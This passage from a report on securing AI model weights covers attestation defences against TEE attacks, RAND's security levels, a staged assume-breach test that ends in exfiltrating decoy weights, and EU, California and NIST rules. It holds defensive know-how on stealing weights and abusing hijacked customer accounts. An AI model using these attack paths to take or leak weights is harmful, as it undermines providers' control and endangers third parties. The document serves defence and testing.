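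The protection is more useful when the customer is honest and the attacker is far away. TEE.fail requires both control of the operating system and physical access to the server. An intruder with the administrators' passwords has the first, but still has to get someone into the server room. Without the protected environment, the same intruder could copy the weights from memory over the network. Needing an accomplice on site would probably stop most criminals, though not a state intelligence service. Possible accomplices include maintenance contractors and anyone who handles the machines during delivery.

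### Checking which machine is asking

An attacker can use these attacks without opening the customer's server. They can buy a similar server, extract its attestation key at home and use a hijacked customer account to request the model's key. Ordinary attestation shows that a genuine chip signed the report, but not where the chip is or who owns it.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor closes this gap by using each processor's unique identifier. The organisation that owns the machines signs a certificate for each identifier, and the key-release service rejects any report from a processor without this certificate. A stolen attestation key doesn't help an attacker, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests. Intel has proposed a similar system for its own chips, and AMD has one for cloud companies.

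TEE Anchor assumes that the organisation signing the certificates is trustworthy and guards its machines. A compromised customer doesn't meet that assumption, since an intruder might use its signing key to approve their own server. The provider should therefore record the processors' identifiers itself when it installs the machines, and keep the signing key. This would prevent an attacker from getting their own server approved, but would not stop an attack on one of the customer's registered machines.

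Researchers are also trying to make the weights harder to use if an attacker reads them. *CloakLM* (2026) splits up and rearranges the weights in the graphics chip's memory, so a raw copy of that memory would be scrambled. This protection fails if the attacker also learns how to put the pieces back in order. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes dedicated secure hardware for holding weights, but a provider can't rely on that for a deployment today.

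### Deciding whether to deploy

A provider can get a rough idea of whether a site is worth the risk by comparing its profit with the chance of a theft:

*largest loss worth risking = yearly profit from the site ÷ yearly chance of theft*

Suppose a site earns $2 million a year and has a 1% yearly chance of losing the weights. Deploying there makes sense only if a theft would cost less than $200 million. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the yearly chance of theft, so a provider should try a range of values. With 50 such sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 39%, and a provider should expect to lose any model it distributes that widely.

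Supplying a smaller or older model reduces the harm from a theft without requiring better security on the customer's machine. This suits customers with a narrow task, such as summarising medical notes or sorting bank documents, but not those who need the provider's newest model. It works best when open models are already nearly as good, because a thief then gains little.

**Keeping the hardware under the provider's control** removes the risk posed by the customer's administrators. Amazon's on-premises service works this way. This makes sense when the law requires data to stay in the building but doesn't say who must operate the computers. The customer still controls physical access to the building, so the risk of a physical attack remains.

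If the customer cares about privacy rather than where the model runs, the provider may not need to move the weights. In Cohere's service, the customer's software encrypts each request so that only the protected environment can read it, not Cohere or the cloud company. A physical attack on the hardware could also expose the customer's prompts. The provider also can't read the prompts to look for misuse, which makes a hijacked account harder to detect.

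A sealed and monitored site is worth its cost for a few large customers, such as a national bank with a guarded data centre. The provider inspects the machines on delivery, locks them in a cage with cameras and alarms that report to its own staff, and requires two people to be present whenever someone opens the cage. An attacker normally has to switch a server off to fit an interposer, so the provider should also treat any unexplained restart as a possible attack. Because an inspection afterwards may find nothing, the safest response is to remove that processor from the approved list and replace it, which is expensive but affordable if restarts are rare. If a site has no outside connection, these warnings can't reach the provider remotely, so it would need its own staff there.

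Contracts and marked copies help most with an established customer that has a lot to lose. A contract can let the provider inspect the site and require the customer to report break-ins promptly. The provider marks each customer's copy by making small, distinctive changes to the weights, so it can trace a leaked file to one site. Marking discourages a customer from selling the weights, but it doesn't prevent theft, and a thief may be able to weaken the mark by training the model further. The mark also doesn't show whether the customer leaked the weights or an intruder stole them. A provider should rely on these measures alone only for a model whose loss it could tolerate.

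A provider should refuse to run a model on a customer's hardware if theft of the weights would seriously harm third parties. *AI Security Priorities* warns that someone who has the weights could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the modified model widely. A provider should therefore keep models that can write working exploits or help with biological weapons off customers' premises until hardware can withstand an attacker who has physical possession of it. It should also refuse if the customer insists on running the key-release service itself, or if a government the provider would not trust with the weights controls the site.

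## Testing the defences and setting a security target

Whether a model is safe to run in a given place depends on who might try to steal it. A provider can't afford to stop every attacker, so it has to decide which ones its defences as a whole should stop. It then has to test whether those attackers would fail.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for choosing a security target comes from RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. The report also lists the minimum measures expected at each level.

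| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that affect attacks through customers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Outside security reviews and bug bounties |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A limit on requests per credential, blocking of malicious queries, tests by an elite outside team |
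| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Output limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing, trial thefts of the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Constant response times, so that timing reveals nothing |

The scale covers only the theft or imitation of weights, including model extraction and distillation, and not the misuse of legitimate APIs. A provider could therefore reach SL4 and still serve someone using a stolen key for three weeks, so providers need a separate target for customer access.

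For ordinary keys, the provider can set its security target as a maximum loss, since an amateur and a spy can do much the same with a leaked key. For restricted models, it also has to consider its partners' security. At SL3, RAND expects an organisation's suppliers to be as secure as the organisation itself, so a provider that gives a poorly protected contractor access to its best model has not met SL3.

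To set a security target for model weights, the provider can first estimate the damage a theft would do and then consider who would put resources into stealing them. If free models are nearly as good, few skilled attackers will try. A model that writes working exploits would interest intelligence services, which suggests a target of SL4 or higher.

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers describes one attacker more exactly. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines a "non-state external threat" as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with no existing access to the target organisation. A hijacked contractor has access, so it probably belongs in the code's separate category of insider threats. A hijacked ordinary customer doesn't fit either category well, so the provider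 should name that attacker explicitly.

These estimates can also become outdated. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. The agent that attacked Perplexity already did two weeks of work that would once have needed a team. A provider should reassess its likely attackers whenever much stronger models become available.

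The levels are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about output limits, which some thought were very useful and others thought were ineffective and harmful to honest users. RAND says its lists are not a complete standard, and that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

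### Work on the fifth level

In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and said that achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip suppliers, that is developing a roadmap and a standard for SL5. The first revision of an SL5 standard concentrates on work that takes years, such as construction and buying hardware, so that SL5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029.

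Serving customers is one of the hardest parts of meeting SL5. At this level, weights stay on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. RAND says more research is needed before a provider can run a production model at SL5, and recommends developing sealed devices that hold the weights and offer only a narrow interface.

A later RAND report extends the scale to algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

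### Starting the test inside a customer's account

In an assume-breach test, the provider gives testers a customer's account and asks them to go beyond its permissions. The testers don't have to steal a password first, so they can concentrate on what an attacker could do after logging in. This suits customer-side attacks, which begin with a valid login.

The test account needs months of ordinary traffic, several keys and an administrator, because the provider's detectors compare new activity with old. The provider sets up decoy tenants with planted files, so testers can prove they crossed a boundary without touching a real customer's data. A few managers know about the test and can stop it, but the provider doesn't tell the staff who respond to alarms, because they would then watch for it.

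The testers work through four stages:

1. They use an ordinary API key from an unfamiliar machine, first quietly and then as a reseller would.
2. They use the customer's administrator login to create more credentials and raise limits.
3. They run code in the customer's sandbox and try to reach the decoy tenants and internal systems.
4. They take control of an inference server that holds a file of random numbers as large as the real weights, and try to send the file out.

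If a barrier holds, the provider records the result and then lets the testers past it. Otherwise, a strong sandbox would leave the limits on outgoing traffic untested. The last stage resembles the automated and manual theft attempts that RAND expects at SL4.

### An example with pass and fail values

Suppose the customer normally spends $200 a day and the testers, posing as a reseller, spend $1,000 an hour. The values below are illustrative, and a provider should set its own based on the losses it can accept.

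| Measure | How to count it | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the first reseller request to the first alarm that someone or something acts on | 15 minutes or less | Over an hour |
| Time to revocation | From that alarm to the last request that works with any of the testers' credentials | 15 minutes or less | Over an hour |
| Money spent before cut-off | List price of all the testers' requests | $500 or less | Over $2,000 |
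| Other tenants reached | Decoy tenants whose files the testers read or changed | None | One or more |
| Data moved out | Decoy weights received outside in 24 hours, and any planted backup key | 1 GB or less, and no key | Over 10 GB, or any key |
| Honest accounts stopped | Ten control accounts that imitate a product launch | None | Two or more |

If a result falls between the two columns, the provider fixes the weakness and repeats that stage.

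Revocation time runs until the testers' last successful request, because revoking one key achieves little if they have already created another. The dollar limits are the time limits multiplied by $1,000 an hour, which gives $500 for half an hour and $2,000 for two hours. At the $125,000 an hour used earlier as a stress test, half an hour would cost $62,500, so fast detection doesn't replace a spending cap.

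Copying a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days at 1 GB a day and 100 days at 10 GB a day. Keys need a separate count because they are too small to register in a measure of data volume. The testers shouldn't find a backup key on an inference server. The control accounts are needed because a provider could do very well on the other five measures by suspending every customer whose traffic grows.

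The provider in METR's case would have failed this test badly, since the thief used the key for three weeks. A provider should therefore repeat the exercise with a research partner whose use is erratic and with a customer whose prompts it can't store. It should report those results separately, because a good average could hide a total failure for one kind of customer.

One pass also proves very little. If *n* independent runs all succeed, the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the results, at 95% confidence, is:

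*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If the defences pass every run, a provider can be 95% confident that their failure rate is below 95% after one run, 26% after ten and 5.6% after 52. The provider can automate the first stage and run it every week, so that its human testers can work on the stages that need invention. Even after 52 passes, this estimate applies only to attackers who behave like the test.

### What common evidence proves

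Customers and partners rarely see results like these. They usually get a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against published criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. These reports are good evidence that a company keeps up with routine security tasks, such as removing former employees' access on time, but the auditor only checks controls that the company has described and doesn't try to break in.

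The scope of an audit report also matters, because an accurate audit of a provider's own systems could still leave out an outside vendor like the one in the Mythos incident.

A penetration test shows what its testers managed to do with the time and access they had. Readers should check whether the testers started with a customer account and whether they could attack the sandbox and the inference servers. They should also check whether anyone tested the fixes, since a first fix can leave a gap, as AWS's did in AgentCore. For SL3, RAND recommends a well-funded outside team with access to the design and code, which costs much more than a standard test.

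Bug bounties bring in people with ideas the provider's staff didn't have. METR, for example, paid an independent researcher for reporting a database bug that its staff missed. A lack of reports is weak evidence of security, though, because the provider can't tell whether anyone looked hard. Bounty programmes also often forbid heavy traffic and access to other customers' data, so they don't test how quickly the provider would catch a reseller.

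Safety frameworks and risk reports are providers' own accounts of what they do. Outsiders can hold providers to these accounts, but they seldom include numbers. Anthropic, for example, doesn't disclose its limit on outgoing traffic. A provider could disclose more at little risk by publishing its median and worst detection times from assume-breach tests, since these times don't reveal how the detector works.

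### What the law and official guidance require

The European Commission's ***Code of Practice for GPAI*** (2025) offers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models one way to comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must name the attackers it intends to withstand, and must protect its models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

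The code's detailed measures mostly concern model weights. They include output limits, confidential computing where appropriate, outside reviews, frequent red-teaming (simulated attacks) and bug bounties. A company can use other measures that achieve the same objectives. It must explain to the EU's AI Office how its measures meet its security target, including how far they follow guidance such as the RAND report. That gives RAND's scale some official standing, but the code doesn't require a particular level.

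The code gives customer access much less attention. It mentions restricting an API to vetted users as one possible safety measure, but has no specific rules for stolen customer keys or the resulting bills. Its reporting rules are broader, giving a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, such breaches include both theft of weights and cyberattacks, so a serious attack through a hijacked account could qualify.

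Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may prove compliance in other ways, and that following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. It also explains that the Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) puts the threshold at annual revenue above $500 million. The duty is binding, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. Developers may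 also redact details from their published documents to protect cybersecurity or trade secrets, as ZwillGen notes.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorised access to weights or their exfiltration only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas under the EU code the theft itself is a reason to report. The provisions on weights don't cover a thief who only uses a customer's key.

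**The control overlays from NIST**, the US standards agency, are still unfinished. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) sets out five planned uses, including one for developers, and lists model weights among the components to protect. The project replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in its name in October 2026 to follow an executive order.

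NIST had aimed to publish a first draft of its AI security overlays for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. A year later, its project page still listed only a concept paper and an outline. The outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), is for the predictive AI overlay, not the developer overlay that would matter most to a model provider. Organisations will be free to choose how many of the suggestions they adopt.

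| Rule or guidance | Theft of weights | Abuse of customer access | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, in detail | Partly, through vetted access and incident reports | Voluntary, but supports a binding law |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, mainly through disclosure | Not in its provisions on weights | Yes, for developers above the revenue threshold |
| NIST's overlays | Planned | Possibly, through general access controls | No, and unfinished |

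None of the three sets a deadline for cutting off a stolen customer key, but large customers can negotiate one. A contract could require the provider to run a yearly assume-breach test, share the measured times with the customer, and pay for any fraudulent use that continues beyond the time it achieved in the test.
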